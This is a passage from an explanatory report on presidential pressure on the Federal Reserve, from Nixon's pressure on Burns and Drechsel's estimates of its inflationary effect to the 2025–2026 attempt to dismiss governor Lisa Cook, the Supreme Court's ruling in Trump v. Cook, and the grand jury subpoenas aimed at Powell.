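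Nixon also pressured Burns through his power to appoint governors. On 24 December he and his budget director, George Shultz, discussed a recent talk with Burns about appointments. Shultz thought the talk had shown Burns that "he doesn't have complete control". Nixon said he would not let Burns name his own people, and he never nominated Burns's apparent favourite for an open seat.

Nixon was angriest in February, even though the Fed had eased a great deal by then. He and Shultz were watching M1, a narrow measure of the money supply that had grown slowly in late 1971. A broader measure, M2, was growing much faster, and Abrams thinks they would have worried less if they had relied on it. Nixon also knew monetary policy takes months to affect the economy. He told Burns he didn't care what the Fed did in April, but anything before then could hurt him in November.

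### Leaks and threats

The White House was meanwhile attacking Burns through the press. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later described a steady stream of anonymous leaks. One was about a plan to enlarge the Fed's board so that Nixon could appoint a majority, and another was about a plan to give the White House more control over the Fed. A third was a false story that Burns had asked for a large pay rise, when he had suggested a pay cut. Enlarging the board would have required an act of Congress, but even without asking Congress, Nixon could use the leak to remind Burns that the law could change.

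Burns recorded Nixon's pressure on him in a private diary that became public in 2008. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) quotes a March 1971 entry in which a journalist warned Burns that White House operatives "had their bayonets out" for him. In July, Burns wrote that Nixon was behaving like an emperor and expected him to "toe the mark". That autumn, Nixon sent him a "stern letter" urging him to expand the money supply. Burns told Nixon in November that the Fed would not let the money supply fall, and the following February that it would not starve the economy.

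### Whether Burns obeyed

Nobody has found a diary entry in which Burns admits to changing policy for Nixon. The case that he did rests largely on the Fed's actions. Christina and David Romer estimated that in the last quarter of 1971 alone, interest rate policy was more than 1.5 percentage points looser than the Fed's usual response to economic conditions implied. Votes on the FOMC are also consistent with the case. Before the 1972 election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes under Burns were for tighter money than the committee chose. From then until Nixon resigned, 12 of 17 were for easier money.

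Burns may simply have believed in what he was doing. He doubted that tight money could stop inflation, which he blamed on causes such as the power of trade unions. He had called for wage and price controls since May 1970, against the wishes of Nixon's own economists, which suggests he was not simply doing the president's bidding. Nixon imposed controls in August 1971. With prices held down by law and unemployment near 6%, a sincere economist could conclude that easy money would create jobs without adding much inflation. The Minneapolis Fed's memoir *Remembering William McChesney Martin Jr* says that Burns turned out not to be a "safe" Nixon man and clashed with the White House several times. And in 1960, when he held no public office and no president was pressuring him, Burns had recommended looser credit before an election.

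Abrams concedes that the motive may never be settled, but wonders whether Burns would have sided with Hayes without his political tie to Nixon. Burns's shift from predicting recovery in October 1971 to demanding more aggressive action in December is hard to explain by conviction alone, since unemployment rose by only 0.2 points in the final month. Pressure probably made the easing earlier and larger than it would otherwise have been, though Nixon did not have to push Burns very far because he had picked someone who already tended to agree with him.

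### How much of the inflation came from pressure

Consumer prices rose 3.6% in 1972, 9.6% in 1973 and 11.8% in 1974. Abrams argues that the pre-election easing helped set off the inflation and the recession that followed. Drawing on further tapes, Abrams and Butkiewicz (2012) conclude in *The Political Business Cycle* that Nixon understood the risks and accepted long-term harm to the economy in exchange for re-election.

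Other causes contributed to the inflation. The controls had held prices down, and prices caught up when the government lifted the controls in 1973. Nixon had ended the dollar's convertibility into gold in August 1971, and oil prices rose sharply from late 1973. Inflation had been a problem since the mid-1960s, well before Burns arrived.

Drechsel tried to isolate the effect of political pressure, starting with the daily schedules of presidents from Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 to Barack Obama in 2016, which log meetings and calls almost minute by minute. The schedules contain more than 800 interactions between presidents and Fed officials. These lasted 53 minutes on average, and 92% were with the chair. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. A typical quarter had about 3, but Nixon and Burns had 17 in each of the last two quarters of 1971.

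A president may call a meeting to hear about a recession rather than to apply pressure, and the recession then explains both the meeting and the rate cut that follows. Drechsel therefore used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each of several quarterly series from the past values of all of them. The series were the number of interactions, a short-term interest rate, the price level, real GDP, government spending and the budget deficit. Whatever the equations fail to predict in a quarter must come from new shocks, and it is difficult to tell which of these were political.

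Drechsel defined a political pressure shock as one that raises the number of interactions, lowers the interest rate and raises prices. He also drew on the history of Nixon and Burns, requiring the shock to account for more of the surge in meetings in late 1971 than all other shocks combined. He placed no condition on GDP, so the data can show a boom, a slump or neither.

A pressure shock that adds 10 interactions in one quarter lowers the interest rate by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4% higher after several years. Half of Nixon's pressure over six months would be 17 interactions, which by simple scaling would raise prices by about 7%. The estimated effect on GDP is near zero but highly uncertain, and unemployment does not change. An ordinary interest rate cut, estimated with data up to 1987, raises GDP by about 2% after two years and affects prices only briefly.

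Drechsel's explanation is that people notice the pressure and come to expect inflation. Five or six years after a pressure shock, professional forecasters expect inflation about four points higher than before, compared with about one point after an ordinary easing of the same size. This resembles the outcome in Barro and Gordon's model where the public foresees the government's temptation to inflate and the country gets inflation without extra jobs. But forecasters' expectations start to climb only after about three years, too late to explain why GDP fails to rise in the first two.

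The estimates also suggest that pressure accounted for a modest part of 1970s inflation. By the same scaling, all 34 of Nixon's interactions with Burns in late 1971 would raise prices by about 14%, while US prices doubled between 1971 and 1981. Drechsel does find further pressure shocks under Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, for whom there is much less documentary evidence.

How far to trust the estimates depends mostly on how much weight to give one episode, in late 1971. Without the condition on that episode, the estimated effect on prices is centred near zero after three quarters. The method also assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the size and persistence of the increase are findings. Even these are uncertain. The range that contains the true effect with 68% probability lies above zero at several horizons, but researchers in many fields would want a higher probability.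 The effect also weakens when Drechsel leaves out the years before 1951, although the Treasury had most control over the Fed in those years.

In *Discussion*, a response to an early version of Drechsel's paper, Handlan (2024) also raised the many other shocks of the 1970s. Drechsel tested whether these could explain the main result by estimating a general inflationary shock in late 1971 without using the meetings. This shock raised prices only briefly and raised GDP strongly, so the events of 1971 do not by themselves produce the main result. A simpler model that uses the meetings but gives no president special treatment also finds prices 4% to 5% higher after several years. Adding Johnson's pressure on Martin as a second episode gives similar results, but this is weaker support than it seems because Martin raised rates in December 1965.

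Counting meetings also misses pressure that presidents apply in public. The calendars of Fed chairs show only nine interactions with Donald Trump in his first term. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) used a language model to classify four decades of news articles and identified 2018 and 2019, in the middle of that term, as a major episode of pressure for lower rates.

Most of the inflation in Drechsel's estimates comes years after the pressure, and that delay may be the more relevant result for a president. Nixon's approval rating rose to 62% around the November 1972 election, which he won in a landslide.

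### Reagan's order to Volcker

Paul Volcker, who became chair in 1979, raised interest rates high enough to end the inflation, causing a deep recession. But he too sometimes yielded to pressure. In early 1980 President Carter wanted limits on consumer credit to show he was serious about inflation. All the Fed's governors opposed the idea. In the Federal Reserve Board's *Oral History Interview Paul A. Volcker* (2008), Volcker recalled that the board did not feel it could refuse outright, so it agreed to the controls and designed them to do as little as possible. Consumers stopped borrowing anyway, and the economy fell into a short, sharp recession. That September, weeks before the election Carter lost, the Fed raised the discount rate from 10% to 11%.

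In the summer of 1984 President Ronald Reagan, who was running for re-election, called Volcker to the White House. They met in the library, and Volcker later guessed that this was because it had no recording equipment. Reagan said nothing, but his chief of staff, James Baker, told Volcker that the president was "ordering" him not to raise interest rates before the election, according to Volcker's memoir, as quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Paul Volcker is worried about something worse than inflation* (2018). In a slightly different account from 2008, Volcker recalled Baker saying that the president wanted to give him an order.

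Volcker was not planning to raise rates. Market rates had risen because the near-collapse of a large bank, Continental Illinois, had made banks nervous about lending to each other, and he would have liked to bring them down. He couldn't say so without letting Reagan take the credit, and he would not say "Yes, sir", so he said nothing and left. He thought there would have been a confrontation if he had been intending to raise rates.

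The Fed's target for the federal funds rate began to fall in September, two months before the election. Anyone who knew of the order could have taken this for obedience. Martin's defiance in 1965 was visible because he raised rates when the president wanted them low. Burns lowered rates when Nixon wanted them lower, and only secret tapes and a private diary showed how hard Nixon had pushed. Volcker's policy happened to match the order, so interest rates alone could not distinguish his case from Burns's. Data like Drechsel's would count the meeting as one interaction, the same as a lunch.

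Volcker had promised Senator William Proxmire to report any political pressure on monetary policy, but he told neither Proxmire nor the FOMC about the order. He reasoned that it had made no practical difference and that, if it became public, it would raise questions that could hurt the Fed. In 2008 he said he still wondered whether staying silent had been the right decision.

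## The attempt to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook

Lyndon Johnson gave up on firing William McChesney Martin after an adviser told him that disagreement over interest rates was not a legal ground. Donald Trump also wanted lower interest rates, but when he tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, he said it was because there was reason to believe she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she joined the board. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111 years. Cook sued and has kept her seat so far, but Trump has been trying again to dismiss her since October 2026.

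### From the accusation to the injunction

President Joe Biden appointed Cook in 2022 to finish another governor's term, and a year later nominated her for a full term that runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates part of the mortgage market, posted on social media a letter to the attorney general accusing her of fraud. According to the opinions in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Cook borrowed $203,000 in June 2021 to buy a property in Michigan and agreed to make it her main home for at least a year. Fourteen days later she borrowed $540,000 for a property in Georgia and agreed to the same condition. Lenders often charge less interest on a loan for a main home, and falsely claiming that a property is one can be a crime.

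Less than 30 minutes after Pulte's post, Trump demanded on social media that Cook resign. Two days later he told reporters he would fire her if she didn't, and on 25 August he sent her a letter removing her immediately. He wrote that she "may have made false statements", that this showed at least gross negligence, and that he had no confidence in her integrity. Nobody in the administration had explained the evidence to her or asked her to respond to it.

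Cook denies committing fraud. Her lawyers, Abbe Lowell and Norman Eisen, say that she made an "inadvertent error," that she described one of the properties as a vacation home in other documents, and that Trump and a third of his cabinet reportedly did the same thing (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*). When the case reached the Supreme Court, no judge had tested any of this, and the record did not contain the mortgage papers. Justice Clarence Thomas noted that Cook had presented no evidence that the accusation was false.

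On 28 August Cook sued Trump, the Fed's board and Jerome Powell, who was then its chair. Including the Fed mattered because a dismissal takes effect only when someone at the central bank stops counting the governor's vote. Justice Samuel Alito later remarked that Powell and the board had never tried to put the dismissal into effect. On 9 September a district judge ordered them to let Cook stay while the lawsuit continued. The judge thought she would probably win, reasoning that "cause" covered only conduct in office and that the constitution entitled her to notice and a hearing.

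The administration appealed the order, but Powell and the board, whom it bound, did not challenge it. On 15 September an appeals panel voted 2–1 to leave the order in force, and it remained so for the nine months that the case then spent at the Supreme Court. Cook kept her job throughout, whereas Turkey's dismissed governors had lost theirs before any judge could review their dismissals.

### The government's arguments and the majority's answers

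The justices had to decide only whether to suspend the judge's order until the lawsuit ended. To get the suspension, the government had to show that it was likely to win. It accepted that a president may not dismiss a governor over policy or for no reason, so the dispute was about what else the law required and who could enforce it.

| Question | Government's position | Majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
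| Can a court review whether there was cause? | No, the president alone decides | Yes, because Congress did not rule it out |
| What counts as cause? | Any concern about conduct, ability, fitness or competence | A substantial reason that implies unfitness for the post |
| What must happen before a dismissal? | Nothing in particular | Notice of the charges and a chance to respond |
| Can a court keep the governor in office during the lawsuit? | No | Yes, if she meets the usual conditions for such an order |

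Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson. He argued that if the government were right about the first, second or fourth question, presidents could in effect dismiss governors at will.

The government had conceded that judges could step in if a president named no cause. Roberts replied that a judge must decide what "cause" means before deciding whether a president has named one. The wording of the law seems to have mattered less than whether a court would act on it quickly. Turkey's law was worded more strictly than the vague American phrase "for cause", but no Turkish court reinstated anyone under it, while an American judge enforced "for cause" within 15 days.

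The majority also rejected Cook's definition of cause. She had argued that the word covers only the grounds Congress lists in other laws, such as inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance, and that private conduct before she took office could never qualify. Roberts found this too strict and the government's version too lenient. He called for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Drawing on an 1879 New York case, he said the central question was whether the stated cause truly implies unfitness or the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement.

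Roberts justified a high threshold by its effect on governors whom nobody has yet accused of anything. He wrote that if any past mistake could serve as a pretext for dismissal, a governor would know it, and that knowledge would influence what the governor said and how they voted. The majority saw the main danger as the quiet compliance that Lohmann described.

The majority also considered how the public sees the Fed. Roberts cited Alexander Hamilton, who argued in 1790 that "suspicion" of political control would weaken a national bank's credit, and would do most harm when the country most needed the bank to be sound. The Fed's design therefore depends on "the *appearance* of independence" as well as the fact. This concern fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which holding inflation down when the public expects it to rise does more harm than letting it rise. If public belief matters, dismissing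 a governor on weak grounds does damage even when the successor turns out to be honest, which is a reason for the law to require stronger grounds for removing a governor than for removing an ordinary official.

The majority decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump had not followed the right procedure. The Supreme Court had said in 1901 and 1903 that "notice and hearing are essential" before removing an official who has a fixed term. Roberts presumed that Congress knew this rule when it wrote the Federal Reserve Act in 1913. Cook was entitled only to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and the whole exchange could take place in writing. The government suggested that Trump's post telling her to resign had been enough notice. Roberts answered that the post contained neither a clear charge nor an invitation to reply, so the dismissal was void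 from the start.

The answer to the last question in the table may matter more to a central banker than the hearing. Under the government's view, a president could dismiss a governor for an absurd reason, and the courts could at most award back pay years later, after a successor had cast the governor's votes. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two employment boards out of office while they sued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) compares that ruling with the one in Cook's case and concludes that courts can sometimes keep a dismissed official in office during a lawsuit, provided the official is likely to win.

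Two justices in the majority also wrote separate opinions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed that the facts might yet justify dismissing Cook. He also wanted to settle at once that the Fed may remain independent, because even temporary doubt could cause turmoil in the economy and confusion over whether a president could immediately remove several governors. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the case was easy on simpler grounds. In her view, the only harm the government could name was that an official the president disliked had stayed in office, and the lawsuit was about whether he was entitled to remove her.

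### The same day's ruling against other agencies

Kavanaugh had reason to worry about doubt, because on the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the for-cause protection of commissioners at the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that Weingast and Moran had studied. Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner, had sued over her removal. The Court held that the president must be free to dismiss, at will, high-level officials who exercise executive power, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld such protections. It left room for exceptions where a body performs "functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch" and gave the Fed as a possible example. In *Cook* the majority confirmed that exception by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and largely kept out of the president's control.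 The Congressional Research Service describes the Fed as the only exception so far, and suggests that courts may look for similar forerunners from the country's early years when other bodies claim protection. A body as new as an AI evaluator would find it hard to supply one.

### The dissents

Thomas thought that Trump had acted lawfully in every respect. He called "for cause" the weakest protection Congress can give and said that apparent mortgage fraud easily met it. A bank could sack a loan officer for the same conduct, and Cook helps regulate banks. He also thought Cook had no right to a hearing. Congress has expressly required notice and a hearing in dozens of laws, including one for the National Labor Relations Board in July 1935, but not in the Fed's for-cause rule, which it restored a month later after deleting it by accident in 1933. Thomas added that the dismissed officials in the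 1901 and 1903 cases had received no hearing and had still lost.

Roberts replied that those officials lost because they had no fixed terms, so the rule did not cover them. That is a fair answer, but one sentence from two old cases is weak support, and Thomas's argument from the text is a serious one. Thomas's reading has a larger problem, because he considered the standard so low that courts could hardly review whether a president had met it, and he would have presumed that a president's stated reasons were true. A president who wanted lower interest rates could then dismiss a governor just by expressing doubts about the governor's honesty, and the ban on dismissals over policy, which Thomas accepted as part of the statute, would protect nobody.

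Thomas's constitutional objection is harder to answer. The Fed's board writes rules for banks, can fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, and can bar people from working in banking. The First and Second Banks did none of this. The Court had just held in *Slaughter* that officials who use executive power must answer to the president, and Thomas saw no reason to exempt Cook. The majority replied that the principle of keeping politics out of monetary policy had survived, even though the institution had changed. Roberts also warned in a footnote that Congress might not be free to give the Fed further regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

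The history that Roberts relied on also shows that protecting a central bank's directors from dismissal does not necessarily protect the bank. President Andrew Jackson could appoint and remove only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Unable to control the bank, he vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832 and won re-election, and the United States had no central bank for about 80 years.

Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected mainly to how the Court had handled the case. He would have issued a short order in the autumn of 2025, limited to the two points the district judge had decided, and he thought the judge wrong on both. In his view, conduct before taking office can be cause for removal, and a public office is not property that the constitution's due process clause protects. Instead the Court had kept the case for more than 280 days and halted proceedings in the lower courts,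 so nobody had established the facts. The complaint is reasonable, but the delay favored Cook, who stayed in office while the justices deliberated. Under Alito's short order, she would have been out of office while the lawsuit went on.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected most to the majority's constitutional ruling. The government had expressly accepted that the Fed's for-cause rule was constitutional, so neither side had argued the point and the lower courts had not considered it. Barrett wrote that even if the majority was right, the question deserved more than a few paragraphs, given the "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Roberts answered that he had to respond to Thomas and that silence would have left the public in doubt about the Fed. Barrett's criticism of the majority's method seems right. A later Court could cite the lack of argument as a reason to reverse this part of the decision.

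Only Thomas argued that the constitution lets presidents dismiss Fed governors at will, so the justices were less divided over the Fed's independence than the 5–4 vote suggests. But all four dissenters would have suspended the judge's order. With one more vote, Cook would have lost her seat immediately, on grounds that had little to do with whether central banks should be independent.

### What the ruling left open

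The majority did not decide whether the accusation, if true, is cause for dismissal, and its test could support either answer. The alleged offence is financial and Cook's job includes supervising banks, so it has some connection to her duties. She also made two incompatible promises within 14 days, which needs explaining. But she made them before she joined the Fed, and a careless mistake on a form is less serious than fraud. If she did describe one property as a vacation home in other documents, this would support her account, because someone trying to deceive lenders would have had reason to hide it.

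Trump's motive is also in dispute. He had been calling for lower interest rates, and he demanded Cook's resignation within half an hour of the accusation, before anyone could have checked it. It looks as if he wanted a more congenial replacement. But a president can want to replace a governor who did lie to a bank. Roberts's test contrasts real unfitness with a mere wish to replace someone, and doesn't cover cases where both are present. Those may be the usual cases, because a president has little reason to investigate the mortgages of governors who vote as he would like.

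The majority also said that Trump could make another attempt to remove Cook. Barrett had read the judge's order as forbidding him to remove her over the mortgages under any circumstances. In a footnote, Roberts read it more narrowly, as blocking only the dismissal of 25 August 2025 and not stopping the president "from trying again, if he chooses to do so". If he did, Cook could go back to court.

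### The committee of inquiry

Trump took up the invitation in October 2026. The White House memorandum *Establishment of a Committee of Inquiry to Investigate Allegations of False Statements* (2026) created a panel to examine the charges against Cook. Rugaber reported that the panel would question her in a closed hearing at the White House on 5 November and publish a transcript. Trump wrote that his job included "firing subordinates who cannot be trusted to tell the truth". The Fed had raised its interest rate in September, although Trump wanted a cut and had recently appointed a new chair, Kevin Warsh. Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider rate-setting committee, where Cook has one of the 12 votes.

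The panel's name probably came from the ruling. Roberts had mentioned that President William Howard Taft once convened a formal "committee of inquiry" before deciding whether to dismiss two members of a federal board, and cited this as more than the law required. Trump's lawyers therefore chose a procedure that the majority had already described with approval. It also looks more generous than an exchange of letters, which might have been enough.

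The panel is to recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook. Its three members all owe their positions to Trump. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) lists them as Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who heads the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, Trump's choice for labour secretary.

In mid-October, Cook's lawyers called the panel "demonstrably biased" but did not yet rule out attending, according to ABC News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). On 3 November, administration officials warned that the panel might draw "adverse inferences" if she did not attend. The panel then moved the hearing to 14 December. Lowell had said Cook's meetings in Europe made an earlier date impossible, according to EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing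 in White House Removal Inquiry* (2026).

In a letter dated 16 November, Lowell refused on her behalf. He called the panel a façade for a decision Trump had already made, and said that Cook had a duty to the Fed not to take part in a process that would undermine its independence. EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that she would consider appearing if the White House changed the panel's membership and gave her time to study the evidence. Lowell objected particularly to Hassett, saying he had prejudged the case. As of early December, the hearing has not yet taken place.

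Both sides seem to be preparing for the next lawsuit. If Cook attends, she helps the government show that she had her hearing, but if she ignores the panel, a judge may conclude that she had the chance to respond and wasted it. Offering to appear on fairer terms lets her argue later that she wanted a real hearing and never got one.

That argument may or may not succeed, because Roberts required an opportunity to respond but did not say how open-minded the listener must be. Trump has already tried to fire Cook once, so he has a view. If that disqualified him, he could never make the second attempt that the footnote allows. But if his state of mind is irrelevant, he can meet the requirement by holding a hearing whose result he has already chosen. A court could take a middle position and ask whether the panel explained the evidence, gave Cook enough time and addressed her answers. The delay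 to December makes it harder for her to argue that she had too little time.

### Whether the procedure restrains a president or instructs him

A sceptic could read *Trump v. Cook* as showing presidents how to dismiss a central banker. Trump's first attempt failed because he left out a step, and the justices told him what it was. A president can easily complete that step by appointing three loyal officials to hold an afternoon's hearing, and then dismiss the governor as he intended from the start. Roberts conceded that a response from Cook might not have changed Trump's mind.

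The required procedure has still delayed Trump considerably. By 14 December nearly 16 months will have passed since the dismissal letter. Rogoff's point about the value of delay applies here, because Cook could vote on interest rates throughout that period. In Turkey, by contrast, Erdoğan dismissed Naci Ağbal just over a day after an unwelcome rate rise. But most of the delay in Cook's case came from the courts. A hearing in August 2025 would have added only weeks, and the requirement to hold one would not have kept her in office any longer without a judge's order.

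A hearing also ties the president to a particular accusation. Once the panel has published its evidence and Cook's side has replied, the government will find it hard to defend the dismissal later on different grounds. If the evidence is weak, the transcript will help a judge see that. The record is useful only because a judge can review the cause afterwards, a point the government contested and did not win.

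The procedural rule also helped the judges. To rule for Cook on the substance, the majority would have had to say that mortgage fraud is not cause for removal, or that the president's stated reason was not his real one. Courts are reluctant to say either about a sitting president on an incomplete record. Finding that he had skipped a hearing was much easier, and it protected Cook just as well for the time being. When a statute sets out clear steps, cautious judges can enforce them without accusing the president of lying.

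A for-cause rule also changes how a president attacks a governor. Because Trump could not lawfully dismiss a governor over interest rates, he needed to allege misconduct, and a housing regulator supplied mortgage documents. A government holds so much information about its officials that a thorough search will turn up something on many of them. Cook has faced more than a year of litigation and a public accusation of crime. Other governors can conclude from her case that a vote against the president may lead to an investigation of their private lives, even if they would keep their jobs.

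There is no clear sign that the threat has worked. The Fed raised its rate in September 2026, against the president's wishes, more than a year after his first attempt to dismiss Cook became public. The rise makes it unlikely that the committee as a whole was too frightened to defy him, but it does not show what individual members would have preferred without the pressure, or whether some would have acted sooner.

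If Trump dismisses Cook again after the hearing, she can sue and ask a judge to keep her in office, as she did in 2025. This time the government will say that she had notice and an opportunity to respond. Unless the judges find the hearing inadequate, they will have to decide two questions they avoided in June: how serious a governor's misconduct must be to justify dismissal, and how far a court may question the president's stated reason.

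## Other pressure on the Federal Reserve since 2025

Dismissing Lisa Cook would remove one of the twelve votes that set American interest rates. Donald Trump has also tried to influence the other votes in ways that did not require him to show cause for removing anyone. In 2025 he repeatedly threatened to fire Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair until May 2026, and prosecutors he had appointed later opened a criminal investigation into Powell. When seats on the board became vacant, he offered them to people he expected to favour lower rates.

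### Threats to fire Powell

The Fed held its rate at 4.25–4.5% for the first seven months of 2025, but Trump wanted it far lower. On 17 April he wrote that Powell's "termination cannot come fast enough". Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later said in *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* that Trump and his deputies had made at least 100 such attacks.

On Monday 21 April Trump called Powell "a major loser". US stocks fell 2.4% that day, the dollar reached its lowest level in three years, and long-term government bonds lost value. Frightened investors normally buy dollars and American government bonds, so the fall in all three suggested they were losing confidence in American policy. The next evening Trump said he had "no intention" of firing Powell, and stocks rose 1.7% the day after.

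The market moves in April are weak evidence of how investors reacted to Trump's remarks about Powell, because Trump had announced very large tariffs at the start of the month and traders were reacting even to hints about them. On 22 April, stocks had already gained 2.5% before Trump spoke, as hopes rose that the trade dispute with China would ease.

Late in the morning of 16 July, news organisations reported that Trump had told Republican members of Congress he would probably fire Powell soon. Stocks and the dollar dropped within minutes. Yields on two-year government bonds fell while those on thirty-year bonds rose above 5%, as one would expect if investors foresaw lower interest rates soon and more inflation later. About an hour after the first reports, Trump said a dismissal was "highly unlikely" unless Powell had to leave for fraud. Most of the moves reversed, and stocks ended the day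 slightly higher.

At their lowest point that day, stocks had lost less than 1%. Investors may still have expected firing Powell to do serious harm, because prices reflect both how bad an event would be and how likely investors think it is. If the reports raised the perceived chance of a dismissal by 20 percentage points, an actual dismissal would have moved prices about five times as far.

*Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Gómez-Cram, Kind and Kung, 2023) studied Trump's first term in a similar way, measuring how market prices moved in a short window around each tweet that criticised the Fed. After a typical tweet, traders expected lower interest rates, stocks rose and long-term bond yields fell. Investors seem to have thought that the criticism made rate cuts more likely without adding much inflation. The threat of dismissal in July 2025 pushed long-term yields up instead.

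Trump's two retreats fit Lohmann's idea that politicians hold back when others will punish them for crossing a visible line, although advisers had also reportedly warned him against a legal fight. He backed away only from dismissing Powell and kept pressing the Fed in other ways. Two days after the July retreat, he wrote that the United States deserved an interest rate of 1%. On 1 August, after the Fed again left its rate unchanged, he urged the board to "assume control" from Powell, and later that day he fired the head of the agency that publishes employment figures. When he tried to dismiss Cook later in August, markets reacted much more calmly than they had to the reports about Powell.

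### The building costs and the subpoenas

The Fed has been renovating two historic office buildings in Washington, and the estimated cost rose from $1.9 billion in 2023 to $2.5 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2025, Powell told the Senate Banking Committee that the project included no new marble, special elevators, roof gardens or beehives, according to FOX 29's *Federal Reserve Chair Powell under criminal investigation over HQ renovation, report*.

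On 2 July William Pulte, the housing regulator who would accuse Cook seven weeks later, asked Congress to investigate this testimony and suggested that it could give Trump cause to remove Powell. Within hours Trump demanded that Powell resign. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, joined the attack and that the Fed published a rebuttal on its website. Powell asked the Fed's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to review the project. Later in July Trump toured the building site with Powell and publicly challenged him about the costs.

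On 9 January 2026 the federal prosecutor's office in Washington served two grand jury subpoenas on the Fed's board, one for records about the renovation and the other for records about Powell's testimony. A grand jury is a panel of citizens who decide whether prosecutors may bring charges, and a subpoena orders someone to hand over evidence.

Two days later, Powell responded publicly in *Statement from Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell* (2026), calling the building and the testimony "pretexts". He said prosecutors were threatening him because the Fed had set interest rates by its own judgement "rather than following the preferences of the President". Paul Volcker had kept quiet about Reagan's order in 1984, fearing that publicity would hurt the Fed. Powell took that risk, which let senators and investors know about the pressure while they could still act on it.

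The board asked Boasberg to cancel the subpoenas, and both sides agreed that he should if the subpoenas' only or dominant purpose was improper. He reasoned that officials may not do indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly. Since the president may not dictate interest rates, he concluded, prosecutors the president can fire may not use subpoenas to push the Fed's chair towards the rates the president wants. He drew on a 2020 case about Trump's own financial records, in which the Supreme Court warned state prosecutors against using subpoenas to manipulate a president's decisions.

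The timing of the investigation looked suspicious. The office opened it nine years after the board approved the renovation and four years after construction began, and issued the subpoenas the day after Trump reportedly berated a group of federal prosecutors for moving too slowly against his opponents. The government replied that a project so far over budget might involve fraud and that Powell's testimony contained "possible discrepancies", but it did not name any. Boasberg offered to review further evidence in private, but the prosecutors declined. He quashed both subpoenas on 11 March.

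Boasberg acknowledged that most of the evidence concerned Trump's motives, and he had to infer that the prosecutors shared them. The prosecutors asked him to reconsider, insisting that they had acted on legitimate suspicion and setting out a detailed timeline to prove it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In Re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. He refused on 3 April. His inference seems sound, mainly because the prosecutors had turned down an easy chance to show him what they suspected.

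The Supreme Court avoided ruling on Trump's motive in Cook's case, but Boasberg based his decision on the motive. That was easier for him because the government had almost nothing to counter it with, whereas Cook's accusers can point to two mortgage agreements. His ruling is also less secure. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported that Jeanine Pirro, who heads the prosecutor's office, promised to appeal, then in May asked Boasberg to withdraw his rulings so that they would have no legal consequences.

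By then Pirro had closed the investigation and left the matter to the Fed's inspector general, although she said she would "not hesitate to restart" it if the facts warranted, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Probe Into Powell and Fed Building Costs Dropped, Pirro Says* (2026). On 30 September, the inspector general reported finding no crime or misconduct but blamed the Fed for poor cost control, according to Brown's *Fed watchdog clears former chair Powell in renovation probe* (2026). Two contracts for mechanical, electrical and plumbing work had risen from $178 million to $539 million. The overspending deserved scrutiny, but that did not require a grand jury.

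Trump then asked the attorney general, Todd Blanche, to decide what to do about Powell. Blanche said on 2 October that the Justice Department would not reopen the criminal investigation, according to *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell* (Brown, 2026). That week, Trump had renewed his calls for Powell to leave the board.

### The senator who blocked Warsh

Boasberg's ruling did not end the investigation by itself. On 22 April, six weeks after the ruling, Pirro still said she would "not back off". She closed the case two days later.

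By then, Trump needed the Senate to confirm Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, to succeed Powell, whose term as chair would expire on 15 May. The nomination had to pass the Senate Banking Committee, which had 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. Thom Tillis, one of the Republicans, vowed not to support Warsh until the Justice Department dropped what he called a baseless investigation, as The Star's *Justice Dept drops investigation into Fed Chair Powell, removing obstacle to Warsh* (2026) reported. If Tillis and every Democrat opposed Warsh, the committee would tie and the nomination would stall. Tillis was retiring, so Trump could not threaten him with defeat at the next election.

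Other Republican senators also let Trump know they wanted the case closed. On 23 April he told Semafor that someone outside the Justice Department could get the answers he sought. Pirro closed the investigation the next day, and the Senate confirmed Warsh in May.

Markets probably had little to do with this outcome. Gold rose to a record on the first trading day after Powell disclosed the subpoenas, but US stocks ended slightly higher. Tillis had leverage because Trump wanted his nominee confirmed by a deadline, and only the Senate could do that. Without a pending nomination, a single hostile senator could have done much less.

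### What a new chair can control

Trump had an earlier chance to add an ally to the board. In August 2025 Adriana Kugler, a Biden appointee, resigned as governor a few months before her term ended. Trump nominated Stephen Miran, the chair of his Council of Economic Advisers, to serve the rest of her term. The Senate confirmed Miran 48 to 47 on 15 September, the day before a rate-setting meeting.

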